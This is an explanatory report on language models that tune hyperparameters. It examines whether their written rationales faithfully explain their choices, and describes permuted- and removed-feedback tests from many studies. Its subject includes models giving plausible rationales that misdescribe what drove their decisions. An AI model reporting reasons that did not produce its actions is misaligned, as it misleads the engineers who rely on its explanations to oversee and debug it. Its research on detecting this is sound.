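# Stated rationales in language-model tuning, and whether they explain the model's choices

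## How a language model tunes settings and gives its reasons

Nearly every machine-learning system has settings, called hyperparameters, that somebody must choose before it runs. A neural network learns its weights from data, but its designer decides beforehand how many layers it has and how large a step it takes at each update. Good values rarely follow from theory, so people try some, see how well the result performs, and try again. Since about 2023, researchers have also given this job to large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The model receives a description of the task and the results so far, then generates the next values to try. It can also generate a reason for them, for instance that the last learning rate was too high. Older tuning methods output only numbers. Adding a reason in plain English makes tuning more transparent only if the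 reason has something to do with how the model arrived at the values.

### Searching a black box

Tuning is a black-box optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the x that minimises f(x) when f can only be evaluated. Here x is a configuration, meaning one complete set of values for the settings, and f(x) is its score, often the loss on data that the network did not see in training. Loss measures error, so lower is better. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, explains why the problem is hard. The function has no known structure, such as concavity, that a method could exploit. An evaluation returns f(x) but no derivative, so it doesn't show which way to change x to lower the score. Each evaluation may also take hours, which typically limits the number of evaluations to a few hundred.

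Random search, the simplest serious method, draws each configuration independently from the space of allowed values. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that it beats the evenly spaced grids that were then standard, and explained that this is because only a few settings matter much on any one dataset. If there are two settings and only one matters, a three-by-three grid tries three values of that setting in nine trials, while random search tries nine. Random search ignores the scores, so the only reason for each proposal is the random draw that produced it.

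Bayesian optimisation does use the scores. It combines a statistical model of f, fitted to the past results, with a rule for choosing the next point. The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, though *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also lists random forests and Bayesian neural networks among the popular choices. For every untried x, a Gaussian process gives a normal distribution over the possible values of f(x), with a mean and a variance. If the scores carry no noise, the variance is zero at points the search has already evaluated, and it grows with distance from them. The rule for choosing the next point goes by the name of acquisition function, and the most common one is expected improvement:

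EI(x) = E[max(f_best − f(x), 0)]

Here f_best is the lowest loss so far, and the expectation is over the model's distribution for f(x). Expected improvement is high where the model predicts a low loss or is very uncertain. The optimiser evaluates f at the x with the highest expected improvement, refits the model and repeats. People can check its choices without a stated rationale. Anyone with the past results and the code can recompute the expected improvements, confirm that the chosen x has the highest, and change a past loss to see how the proposal changes.

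A language model in the same position can't be checked that way. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe an outer loop that fits every method: the method uses the history of past results to produce a new candidate, the candidate is scored, and the score is added to the history. The methods differ in how they get from the history to the candidate. A language model does this through a computation over billions of weights, and nobody designed that computation as a search rule. It also uses information that a purely numerical method never receives, such as the settings' names.

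On six real-world tasks, Chen and colleagues compared language-model agents that knew what the task and its settings were with agents that saw only anonymous labels. Agents that knew the meanings scored 0.595 on average, and the others scored 0.465, on a scale where 0 marks no gain over the starting data and 1 is the ceiling. Much of what a language model contributes is therefore its prior, meaning what it would propose from its training and the task description before seeing any score.

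That prior can improve results considerably. In the same benchmark's hyperparameter tasks, a language model that simply read the history and proposed the next point scored 0.519, against 0.432 for Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process and 0.273 for random search. On database tuning, the Gaussian process did better, scoring 0.531 against the language model's 0.388. But because the model can propose good settings from its prior alone, a good proposal is weak evidence that it used the results it was shown.

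### The loop and the text it produces

In this report, the tuner is the language model that proposes settings, and a trial is one proposal together with the run that scores it. Before the first trial, an engineer writes a task description covering the system, the settings and their allowed ranges, the score, and the trial budget. A control program adds the history, which is the list of past configurations with their scores, and sends the whole text to the tuner. The tuner generates a rationale, which is the stated reason for its proposal, and a configuration in a format the program can parse. The program checks that the values are legal and runs the system with them. For a neural network, this means training it, which usually takes most of the time and money. The program then adds the configuration and its score to the history and repeats the cycle until the trial budget runs out.

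Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, ran this loop with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They passed the history along either as a growing conversation that kept every earlier reply or as a single fresh message that listed only the past configurations and losses. The two methods performed about equally well, but only the conversation includes old rationales in the input to the next proposal, so a mistaken explanation from trial 3 can still affect the proposal at trial 9.

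Reasoning models, a widely used type of language model, write out a reasoning trace before answering, and it is often far longer than the answer. In a tuning loop, the model might compare several past trials in the trace, consider a learning rate of 0.001, drop it and settle on something else, then write one sentence in the rationale field. Sun (2026) recounts in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced step-by-step reasoning mainly to improve answers, whereas free-text explanations exist to make a prediction accessible to people. A provider may hide the trace or release only a summary, so the engineer's log may contain only the short rationale.

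### An invented example

In the following invented example, a tuner adjusts two settings of a small neural network. The learning rate is the size of the step by which training changes the weights, and the depth is the number of layers.

| | Learning rate | Depth | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 0.01 | 4 | 0.193 |
| Trial B | 0.03 | 3 | 0.215 |
| Next proposal | 0.003 | 4 | not yet run |

The tuner's rationale for the proposal is that the higher learning rate made training overshoot. Training can overshoot when its steps are too large, jumping past the low point where it should settle. The example is plausible because its losses and wording resemble remarks that GPT-4 generated in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

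Trial B differs from trial A in two settings, and the extra 0.022 of loss could come from the learning rate, the missing layer, both, or an unlucky set of random starting weights. The rationale mentions only the learning rate, though most engineers would accept it at a glance. It also explains only part of the proposal. If 0.03 was too high, that is a reason to return towards 0.01, but not obviously a reason to go down to 0.003. The rationale doesn't explain why the depth goes back to 4.

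A learning rate of 0.003 is ordinary, and a language model could well propose it without seeing any scores. So the driver, the factor whose change would most alter the choice, might be the two losses, the learning rates in the history, or the model's prior expectations about learning rates. It might also be something few readers would think of, such as which trial came last in the list.

### Faithful, plausible, correct, complete

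A rationale is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the choice, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for confusing the two. They argued that human approval of an explanation measures its plausibility and can't establish its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether the explanation matched its workings would not need the explanation.

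Jacovi and Goldberg gave a similar warning about judging explanations by results. In their example, a system highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users do better at their task because nice-looking highlights go with right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Similarly, a tuning loop can reach an excellent loss and print sensible rationales throughout, even if those rationales aren't faithful. They also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation is an approximation and loses information.

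Language models can easily produce plausible rationales. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) points out that these models learn from human writing, and that developers then tune them towards responses that human raters like. "The learning rate was too high" is what a textbook would say here, so its plausibility is almost no evidence that it explains the model's choice. A faithful rationale may even sound worse. In the paper's example, a pupil asks for the value of 5!, and the faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, which doesn't help the pupil. For the invented tuner, the faithful rationale might be the disappointing "0.003 is a common value in code like this".

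Whether a rationale is correct about the system is a separate question. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model tracks the world from whether an explanation tracks the model. In tuning, the world is the network, the model is the tuner and the explanation is the rationale. The two relationships are easy to confuse here because the sentence about overshooting is worded as a statement about the network, while the reader takes it as an account of the tuner. One can check the sentence against either, and the results may differ.

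One of the trajectories that Zhang and colleagues printed contains an explanation of the network's performance that looks wrong. After a trial with a loss of 0.215, GPT-4 attributed the result to a shallower and wider network. Yet an earlier trial in the same history had reached 0.179 with the same depth, width, learning rate and regularisation. Only the batch size differed, 16 in the earlier trial and 8 in the later one, so barring noise, the history suggested that batch size was the cause. GPT-4's analysis could still be faithful, since its next choice may have depended on the mistaken explanation.

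Finally, a rationale is complete if it mentions every factor that mattered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that incompleteness should be distinguished from unfaithfulness, because a line of prose must leave out parts of a computation spread across a whole network. If the learning rates and the depths both contributed to the invented proposal, the rationale is incomplete but not false. How far this defence holds is part of a wider dispute about written reasoning. It is of limited help to someone who has to rely on the rationale, because a sentence that omits the factor that drove the choice misleads the reader whether it is called incomplete or unfaithful.

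The invented example can show that a rationale may be correct or faithful without being both. Suppose first that a learning rate of 0.03 does make this network overshoot, but that the tuner would have proposed 0.003 with depth 4 whatever the losses had been. The rationale is then correct but unfaithful. An engineer who reads it learns something true about the network but gets the false idea that the tuner responds to results.

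Suppose instead that the tuner did compare the learning rates and lowered the next one because of that comparison, but trial B actually did badly because of the missing layer. The rationale is then faithful to how the tuner made its choice but wrong about trial B. This is arguably the more useful of the two cases for debugging the loop, because the engineer can see the mistake and correct it, for example by adding a trial that changes only one setting.

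Four questions about the proposal therefore need separate answers, and no answer settles the others.

- Did the losses matter? If someone swaps 0.193 and 0.215 in the history and the tuner still proposes 0.003 with depth 4, the comparison between the two trials probably did not drive the choice.
- Did the learning rate matter? This calls for a change to the learning rates in the history, with the depths and losses left alone.
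- Did the sentence matter? The tuner may generate its configuration from the written rationale, or it may arrive at the same configuration with the sentence deleted or replaced.
- Is the sentence true? Here the tuner drops out of the picture. Someone has to train the network at a learning rate of 0.03 with the depth held at 4, preferably several times from different starting weights, and compare the losses with repeated runs of trial A's configuration.

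## Where to ask for the reason, and what asking does to the tuning

An engineer can ask the tuner for a rationale before the configuration, after it, or in a separate call once the configuration has arrived. With a reasoning model, the engineer can let the model write its trace first and then ask for a short rationale alongside the configuration. The engineer can also run the loop without any rationale. The placement determines whether the written reason could have influenced the proposal, and asking for a reason can itself change what the tuner proposes.

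### Why the order matters

A language model generates text from left to right in small pieces called tokens, and it computes each token from the input and the tokens it has already generated. Let x be the input, meaning the task description, the history and the instructions. Let r be the rationale and c the configuration. The probability of a reply then depends on the order:

Reason first: P(r | x) × P(c | x, r)

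Configuration first: P(c | x) × P(r | x, c)

If the model writes the configuration c before the reason r, it draws c from P(c | x), so the reason can't have caused the choice. If it writes the reason first, it draws c from P(c | x, r), and the reason may have influenced the choice.

In the invented example, suppose the tuner writes that the higher learning rate made training overshoot, and then writes 0.003. The model then computes 0.003 from text that includes this explanation. If it writes 0.003 first, it has to produce an explanation that fits a number it has already chosen, and the same explanation would fit if random search had drawn that number.

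A reason r written before the configuration c can influence it, but P(c | x, r) may be nearly the same for every r, in which case the tuner would choose 0.003 whatever reason it wrote.

A reason given before the configuration often contains a plan, so a reader can compare the two. In one snippet from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4's output attributed a worse loss to a higher learning rate and a smaller depth, and included a plan to reverse both changes. If the next configuration had raised the learning rate again, the stated reason would not have explained it. A match between plan and configuration is weaker evidence, because both may come from the model's prior.

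An instruction to give the values and then explain them may change the configuration because it is part of the input x, even though the explanation itself comes too late to have an effect. Asking for the explanation in a separate call avoids this, because the original input then contains no such instruction. If the second call repeats the original input and the configuration, the model has almost the same context, apart from that instruction, as when it explains its choice at the end of a single reply. But if the provider drops the reasoning trace between calls, the model has to explain the configuration without the text that led to it.

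| Placement | Could the written reason have influenced this configuration? | Could the request have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration, then reason | No | Yes |
| Reason from a separate, later call | No | No |
| Reasoning trace, then configuration, then short reason | The trace could, the short reason could not | Yes |
| No reason | There is none | There is none |

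The order of the reason and the configuration is easy to get wrong when the reply is a JSON object, a machine-readable set of named fields. The model generates the fields in sequence, so if the rationale field follows the learning rate, the model writes its reason after it has set the learning rate, whatever the field is called.

### What published systems ask for

Zhang and colleagues asked for the reason first. After reporting each loss, they asked the model for a line headed "Analysis", with a few sentences on what had worked and what to try next, and then a line headed "Config". They considered the analyses informative for practitioners and useful as summaries of the results, and printed snippets in support. They also acknowledged concerns about whether such explanations are faithful.

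*Large Language Model Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Liu, Gao and Li, 2024) introduces AgentHPO, which divides hyperparameter tuning between two language-model agents. The Creator reads the log of past trials and proposes a configuration with a rationale. The Executor trains the network, analyses the result and adds it to the log. Because the Creator reads this log at every trial, old rationales are part of the input to new proposals.

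Liu and colleagues wrote that these explanations foster trust and understanding, particularly among users who aren't experts. They argue that AgentHPO addresses the lack of interpretability in tuning because its log contains an explanation for each trial. This shows that users receive explanations, but the same argument could be made for a log full of plausible but unfaithful rationales. Separately, AgentHPO with GPT-4 did 6.66% better than random search after ten trials, on average over 12 tasks.

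Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues (2025) made a similar case for reasoning traces in *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection*. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a summary of a dataset and asked for ten models with their settings in one reply, with no feedback from trials. In one version, the input also included good configurations from past tasks. They listed interpretability among the method's advantages because the traces connect features of the dataset to the choices, for example by favouring a certain type of model for data with many categories. Their evidence is a selection of traces in an appendix.

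The performance results give some reason for caution about those traces. Over 22 data-science competitions, the version with past examples beat 72.7% of the other entries on average. Picking configurations at random from the same past examples beat 70.0%. Most of the performance was therefore available without matching the new dataset to an old one, even though a trace may describe a careful match.

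In a simpler experiment, Attia El Hili and colleagues asked models to predict the best value of a single setting and capped the replies at five tokens, too few to include a reason. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, still improved as the researchers added solved examples to its input. A language model can therefore use evidence without writing about it.

When a language model shares the work with another optimiser, its rationale can cover only its own part. In *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025) add a language model to a Bayesian optimiser for scientific experiments. As the search proceeds, the language model writes comments containing remarks on progress and a list of hypotheses, each with a rationale, a confidence level and a point at which to test it. Cissé and colleagues describe this commentary as a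 source of interpretability for the user. Reasoning BO and some other systems also tie proposals to stated hypotheses.

BORA selects points in three ways, and the commentary explains a different amount of each:

- While the search is improving, or when the statistical model's uncertainty is low, the acquisition function selects the point and the language model writes nothing.
- When the search has stalled and uncertainty is high, the language model proposes points of its own, so its rationale could in principle explain the whole choice.
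- When the search has stalled and uncertainty is moderate, the language model picks two of five candidates from the acquisition function. Its rationale might explain why it preferred those two, but the reason that the five were on the list lies in a calculation that anyone can repeat.

Some papers present example explanations as a result in their own right. *A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting* (Saadallah, Andó and Orosz, 2026) includes interpretability among its five research questions. Its system, LLM-AutoOpt, gives a language model a description of the data and the network, plus the best configurations from an earlier run of Bayesian optimisation. The model replies with a single JSON object that includes reasoning fields.

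To assess interpretability, Saadallah and colleagues compared example reasons from LLM-AutoOpt with reasons from a version that lacked the extra information. They found that the second version's reasons were generic, while LLM-AutoOpt's referred to the network and the data, and they concluded that practitioners could audit and trust the process. But a model given more facts has more to mention, so its reasons should sound more specific whether or not those facts drove the choice.

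The configurations in the same paper add to the doubt. In the first trial, both versions proposed the same optimiser (Adam), learning rate (0.001) and batch size (64), so the model didn't need the extra information to arrive at them. LLM-AutoOpt proposed these three values again in both of its other reported trials, although none of the three earlier configurations in its input used Adam. A learning rate of 0.001 is Adam's default in widely used software. The model may have chosen these settings just because they are common.

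In *RACL*, Asla Manzárraga (2026) placed a reasoning agent above a program that plans delivery routes. The agent changes how the program searches, for example by allowing a larger reorganisation of the routes when progress stops. It forms a hypothesis before it intervenes. The explanation for business users comes at the end of the cycle, after the agent has seen the outcome, and can therefore present a lucky guess as a sound plan.

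The paper shows three "representative" decisions, including one that brought no improvement, and leaves testing the explanations with users to future work. Its performance figures come from a fixed policy that Asla Manzárraga distilled from the agent's behaviour. In 18 of 21 cases, this policy matched or beat a simple rule for reacting to stalled searches, but that result doesn't measure the live agent's performance or whether its stated reasons are faithful.

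In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) released LLMTuna, a tuner that doesn't ask its model for a stated reason. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a budget of 300 tokens for a reasoning trace before it answered, but its answer was a fixed JSON object with a value for every setting and no prose.

In one comparison, LLMTuna reached a loss of 0.9780 at its tenth trial, while a standard form of Bayesian optimisation got no lower than 0.9808 in 30 trials. Each method was run only once, but the result shows that a tuner can do well without stating reasons. Stern and colleagues also instructed the model to keep its proposals attributable, presumably by changing few settings at a time so that a change in the score has an identifiable cause. In the invented example, this instruction would have been more useful than the rationale, because trial B changed both the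 learning rate and the depth.

### Whether asking for reasons improves the tuning

Asking for reasons could also have a practical benefit if writing them led to better proposals. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by running their loop with and without the "Analysis" line on 32 tasks. The table shows how many tasks each tuner did better on than random search.

| Tuner and trials per task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
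|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 trials | 14 (43.75%) | 13 (40.62%) |
| GPT-4, 10 trials | 22 (68.75%) | 21 (65.62%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 trials | 26 (81.25%) | 26 (81.25%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 30 trials | 25 (78.12%) | 29 (90.62%) |

Reasoning gave GPT-3.5 only one extra win, but it reduced the model's validation error from an average of 117% higher than random search's to 14% higher. The median difference fell much less, from 3.2% to 0.8%, so writing an analysis seems mainly to have prevented a few very bad runs.

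GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the three, won the same number of tasks with and without reasoning after ten trials, but did worse with reasoning after 30. Its median improvement over random search after 30 trials was 12.1% with reasoning and 18.9% without. Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process won 27 tasks in the same test, more than GPT-4 Turbo with reasoning but fewer than GPT-4 Turbo without it.

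The difference of four tasks could be luck. Even if the two versions disagreed on only those four tasks, one version or the other would win all four by chance one time in eight. If they disagreed on more tasks, chance is an even better explanation. Old rationales can't be the cause, because Zhang and colleagues left them out of the input in the longer runs. If the effect is real, it comes from writing an analysis immediately before the proposal.

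These results come from older models, and the test is harder to repeat on a current one. With GPT-4, removing the "Analysis" line removed all the written reasoning. A reasoning model still writes its trace when nobody asks for a rationale, so an engineer has to test the trace and the rationale separately. The closest experiments on newer models mostly study the trace.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and required both to give reasons in a JSON reply. Turning on their more extensive reasoning modes did not improve the optimisation, but it reduced what the paper calls the "paradox rate" from 50% to 20%. The paper interprets this drop as a sign that the models became more self-consistent and less willing to act on uncertain hypotheses. This is awkward for anyone reading the rationales, because the reasons may become more coherent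 while the proposals get no better.

*POETS* (2026), which trains language models for black-box optimisation, switched reasoning mode off. In preliminary runs of a competing method, reasoning mode had not improved the best result and had made generation at least ten times slower. Other reasons for the choice included training stability, and the models could still reason step by step in the reply itself. This was therefore an engineering decision with some evidence behind it, not a controlled test of rationales.

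An engineer could base the controlled test on *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which compares language models with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with access to a statistical tool. The paper repeated each condition with 15 random seeds, enough for the mean and variance of the results to settle. To test the rationale as well, the engineer would keep the reasoning mode fixed and add or remove only the request for a reason.

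On this evidence, there is little reason to ask a strong model for rationales to get better scores, though the cost is not a strong reason to avoid asking. Zhang and colleagues paid about $8 for ten trials with reasoning on all 32 tasks, or 25 cents a task, which is usually small compared with the cost of training the networks.

### Requests that change the choice

Asking for a reason can change decisions without changing the average score. An experiment on gambling shows this more directly than the tuning studies do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between two options, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. They did so partly because psychologists had found that putting reasons into words can change people's judgements.

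Ge and colleagues asked every question in three forms, ten times each. The model had to answer with only the letter A or B, with the letter and one brief sentence of explanation, or with the letter and a brief mathematical explanation. They compared the answers with those of an ideal agent that always maximises its expected payoff. That agent would take the gamble above, because its expected payoff is 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000.

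Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to the ideal agent's. Asking for a mathematical explanation often left them further from the ideal than the one-sentence request did. This pattern mostly held for conversational models, those without special training in mathematical reasoning. Ge and colleagues suggested that asking such models for mathematics may make them more verbose without making them more rational. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because both kinds of explanation made its choices less like the ideal agent's.

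Reasoning models were steadier as a group, but only four of the seven were clearly stable: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted much like the conversational models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think made the same choices whether they gave a one-sentence explanation or none, but their choices changed significantly when they had to explain mathematically. An engineer therefore can't assume a tuner will be stable because it is a reasoning model, or because a smaller model from the same family is stable.

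Asking for an explanation changed the conversational models' choices, but Ge and colleagues did not separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it. Their instructions mention the letter first. If the models answered in that order, the explanation came too late to affect the choice, and the request alone must have shifted it. If some models explained first, the explanation may have served as reasoning.

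How far this carries over to tuning is uncertain, because the experiment used variations on only three pairs of gambles, while a tuner chooses among many configurations and sees the results of its earlier choices. Still, a tuner also chooses between safe options, such as a small change to the best configuration so far, and risky ones in untried regions. If asking for a reason changes the model's attitude to risk, it could also change how the model chooses between them.

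An engineer can check whether asking for a rationale changes a particular loop's decisions by regenerating a logged decision from its saved input, perhaps ten times with the request and ten times without it, keeping everything else the same. Suppose that in the invented example the tuner mostly proposes 0.003 when it has to give a reason and 0.01 when it doesn't. The rationale for 0.003 could still be faithful, in that it correctly reports what drove the choice under that prompt, but it would not explain what the tuner proposes without the request. An engineer who checks the rationales during development and then drops them to save tokens would therefore be deploying a tuner whose decisions nobody has examined.

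## Testing whether the tuner uses the results it cites

Tuners often justify a proposal by citing past results. The rationale in the invented example, that the higher learning rate made training overshoot, relies on trial B having scored worse than trial A. Researchers can test whether the tuner used that comparison by showing it the wrong scores.

### The permuted-feedback test

The permuted-feedback test keeps all the past configurations and losses but changes which loss belongs to which configuration. Let the history be the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a configuration and each y is its loss. The test gives the tuner the pairs (x₁, y_π(1)), …, (xₙ, y_π(n)), where π is a reordering of 1 to n. The prompt has the same configurations, lowest loss and average loss, and about the same length, but it no longer shows which configuration did well. If the tuner's behaviour changes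 by more than it normally varies, that information must have affected it.

The invented example has two trials, so the only possible reassignment is a swap.

| | Learning rate | Depth | True loss | Loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 0.01 | 4 | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| Trial B | 0.03 | 3 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

After the swap, the higher learning rate is paired with the lower loss. If the tuner proposed 0.003 because the higher learning rate had done worse, it should now be more likely to stay near 0.03 than to propose 0.003 again.

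Several mistakes can spoil the test. A tuner may propose different values when it receives the same input twice, so an engineer needs several proposals from each version of the history. The input may also reveal the true scores elsewhere, such as in old rationales, training curves or a line that identifies the best configuration so far. The engineer has to remove these or change them to match the reassigned scores. A random reassignment may also leave the lowest loss with the same configuration. With three trials, one of the five reassignments does this, and a tuner that only looks for the best configuration would then behave as before.

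An engineer can measure the change in behaviour by running the whole search on shuffled feedback and comparing the final results with those of a normal search. The engineer can also replay one logged decision, which means regenerating it from its saved input, and measure how far the proposal moves. The best-known early study compared final results.

### Models from 2024 did as well with shuffled feedback

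That study comes from biology, but the loop is the same as in tuning. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to choose which genes to switch off in a series of laboratory experiments, in order to find hits, meaning genes that strongly affect some property of the cell. After each round, the model received the results and chose the next batch. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation.

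Gupta, Hartford and Liu (*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, 2025) tested whether the agent used the results at all. They ran it on five datasets with measurements for more than 18,000 genes each. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and a program looked up the results. In the shuffled version, the program randomly reassigned the measured values and the hit labels among the genes before showing them to the agent. The table gives the average number of true hits over five runs.

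| Dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B, true | Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | Qwen-2-7B, true | Qwen-2-7B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 43.6 | 45.0 | 26.0 | 35.4 |

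True feedback gave more hits than shuffled feedback in only six of the 15 comparisons. On the IFNG dataset, Claude found about 79 hits with either kind of feedback, while random selection found 26. Most of Claude's advantage over random selection there must have come from its prior.

This result matters for rationales because BioDiscoveryAgent's reply format includes a reflection and a research plan as well as the list of genes. An agent can therefore comment on its results in every round and still do just as well when those results are wrong.

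Gupta and colleagues concluded that language models don't use experimental feedback in practice. But all three models in the shuffling test date from 2024, and two are small. The paper also covers Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, but not with shuffled feedback. With only five runs per condition, the test could also have missed a modest effect.

### Newer models do use feedback

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) repeated the shuffling test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got a different result. In each of ten rounds, their agent chose 100 genes from a library of about 8,000. They ran it ten times on each of ten search targets. In the shuffled version, they reassigned the hit labels within each round, so the agent still saw the correct number of hits per round.

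| Condition | Average hits |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, true feedback | 29.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, no feedback | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, shuffled feedback | 18.4 |
| Random selection | 11.0 |

The agent found 10.9 more hits with true feedback than with shuffled feedback (p = 0.003), and it did better on all ten targets. It found fewer hits on average with shuffled feedback than with none, though that difference could be chance. On four targets, shuffled feedback reduced hits by 26% to 41%. Wainrib and colleagues attribute this to the agent following up false hits by testing related genes, which an agent that ignored its feedback would not have done.

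The slightly older Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found 21.8 hits with feedback and 20.1 without, not a significant difference. One likely reason is that 45% of the genes it proposed with feedback weren't in the library, so the program filled many of its places with random genes. The model may have learned something from the results but failed to choose valid genes. Something similar could happen in tuning if the model drew a sensible conclusion from a score but then proposed a value outside the allowed range.

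The prompt for Sonnet 4.6 listed the most common name prefixes among the hits and included an instruction to test genes with similar names, since such genes often have related functions. Part of the gain may therefore come from a calculation the program did for the model. A tuner that receives only a list of configurations and losses has to find such patterns itself.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 20 gene screens. It removed the hit labels instead of shuffling them, so the model saw which genes it had tried but not which ones were hits. Each model's score was the number of hits it found divided by the number random selection would find. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 with labels and 4.38 without, and GLM-5.1 scored 4.00 and 3.65. Every language model tested this way did worse without the labels.

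These gains are real but modest, because both models kept more than 90% of their performance when they were given no results. Edwards and colleagues also trained a small specialised network to use feedback, and it gained much more from the labels than the language models did.

Removing the feedback measures how much true results help, while shuffling it also measures the harm that false results do. In Wainrib and colleagues' experiment, true feedback produced 8.9 more hits than no feedback and 10.9 more than shuffled feedback. Removal is the better way to measure how much the feedback is worth, because shuffling can exaggerate the benefit.

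*AgentHPOBench* (2026) tests agents on 30 hyperparameter-tuning tasks taken from recent machine-learning projects. Agents did worse when the researchers hid the intermediate results. Even when they could see the results, some agents stopped improving or lost earlier gains in later trials.

### Using feedback without gaining much from it

Repeated feedback doesn't always improve the outcome, even with a strong model. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to adjust a program that predicts how well protein variants work. The model could change 15 settings, including the training method and the rule for choosing which variants to measure next. The program started with 96 measured variants and received 96 more in each of six rounds. They repeated this on 36 protein datasets.

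In one condition, the model received a new report after each round and could revise its settings. In another, it made a single recommendation in the first round and could not change it later. Results were about equally good in both conditions. The correlation between predicted and true rankings, on a transformed scale, was 0.590 with repeated feedback and 0.600 with one recommendation. The scores for finding the best variants were 0.391 and 0.390, respectively. Replacing the detailed report with a single number also made almost no difference to the ranking score.

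Zeng and Luo don't conclude that repeated feedback is useless, because their data can't rule out a small benefit. They also didn't compare repeated feedback with a single recommendation in the conditions where the model's changes helped most. Still, a rationale in such a system could discuss the latest report at length even though the system would have done about as well without it.

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that models may use scores much more simply than their reasoning suggests. They asked three open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to minimise unknown functions, showing them only the allowed range and the points tried so far, with their values. In one test, where the history contained ten random points, each model's next proposal was always closer to the best point than to the most recent one.

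The models did this even when the prompt told them to act as Bayesian optimisers, which should also explore uncertain regions. Their reasoning traces described the proposals as steps in something like gradient descent, which follows the slope of a function downhill. But a much simpler rule, staying close to the best point so far, also fits the proposals. The models must have used the scores to find that point, so they would probably pass a permuted-feedback test even if their reasoning misdescribed how they used the scores.

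Redko and colleagues also asked models to write and improve programs for graphics processors over five rounds. One version of the task used CUDA, a common language for these chips, and the other used TVM IR, a much rarer one. More rounds generally gave more correct programs in CUDA and fewer in TVM IR. On one set of tasks, for instance, gpt-oss-120b's share of correct programs rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA but fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR.

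Redko and colleagues suggest that models can use feedback well only in areas they know well from training. The comparison can't prove this, because the two tasks differed in other ways, but it shows that a model can respond to feedback and get worse. A test that measures only whether final results improve would miss this kind of response.

### Measuring how far a proposal moves

Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, applied the permuted-feedback test to individual tuning decisions. They used a neural operator, a network that predicts how a physical system changes over time. The network had been trained on one version of an equation, and the tuner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose settings for training it further on another version, such as one for a less viscous fluid, or on a different equation. The tuner chose 12 settings in each of its 20 trials. To reduce the effect of odd replies,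 the control program generated three configurations per trial and ran the one closest to the other two.

The tuner's final network had a lower error than random search's in all 36 runs, and beat that of a standard form of Bayesian optimisation in 35. This doesn't show that the tuner learned from its trials, because its first proposal, made before it had seen any score, typically beat 91.7% of the configurations that random search tried on the same task. Chan and Mora Jimenez therefore tested the prior and the feedback separately.

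#### The prior

To test the prior, they changed the task description that the tuner saw before the first trial. It described the advection equation, in which a shape moves at constant speed, or Burgers' equation, in which steep fronts can form, or it gave no equation. The median learning rate in the tuner's first proposal was 0.001 with the advection description and 0.0005 in the other two conditions. This happened whichever equation the network had to learn, so the description alone doubled the proposed learning rate.

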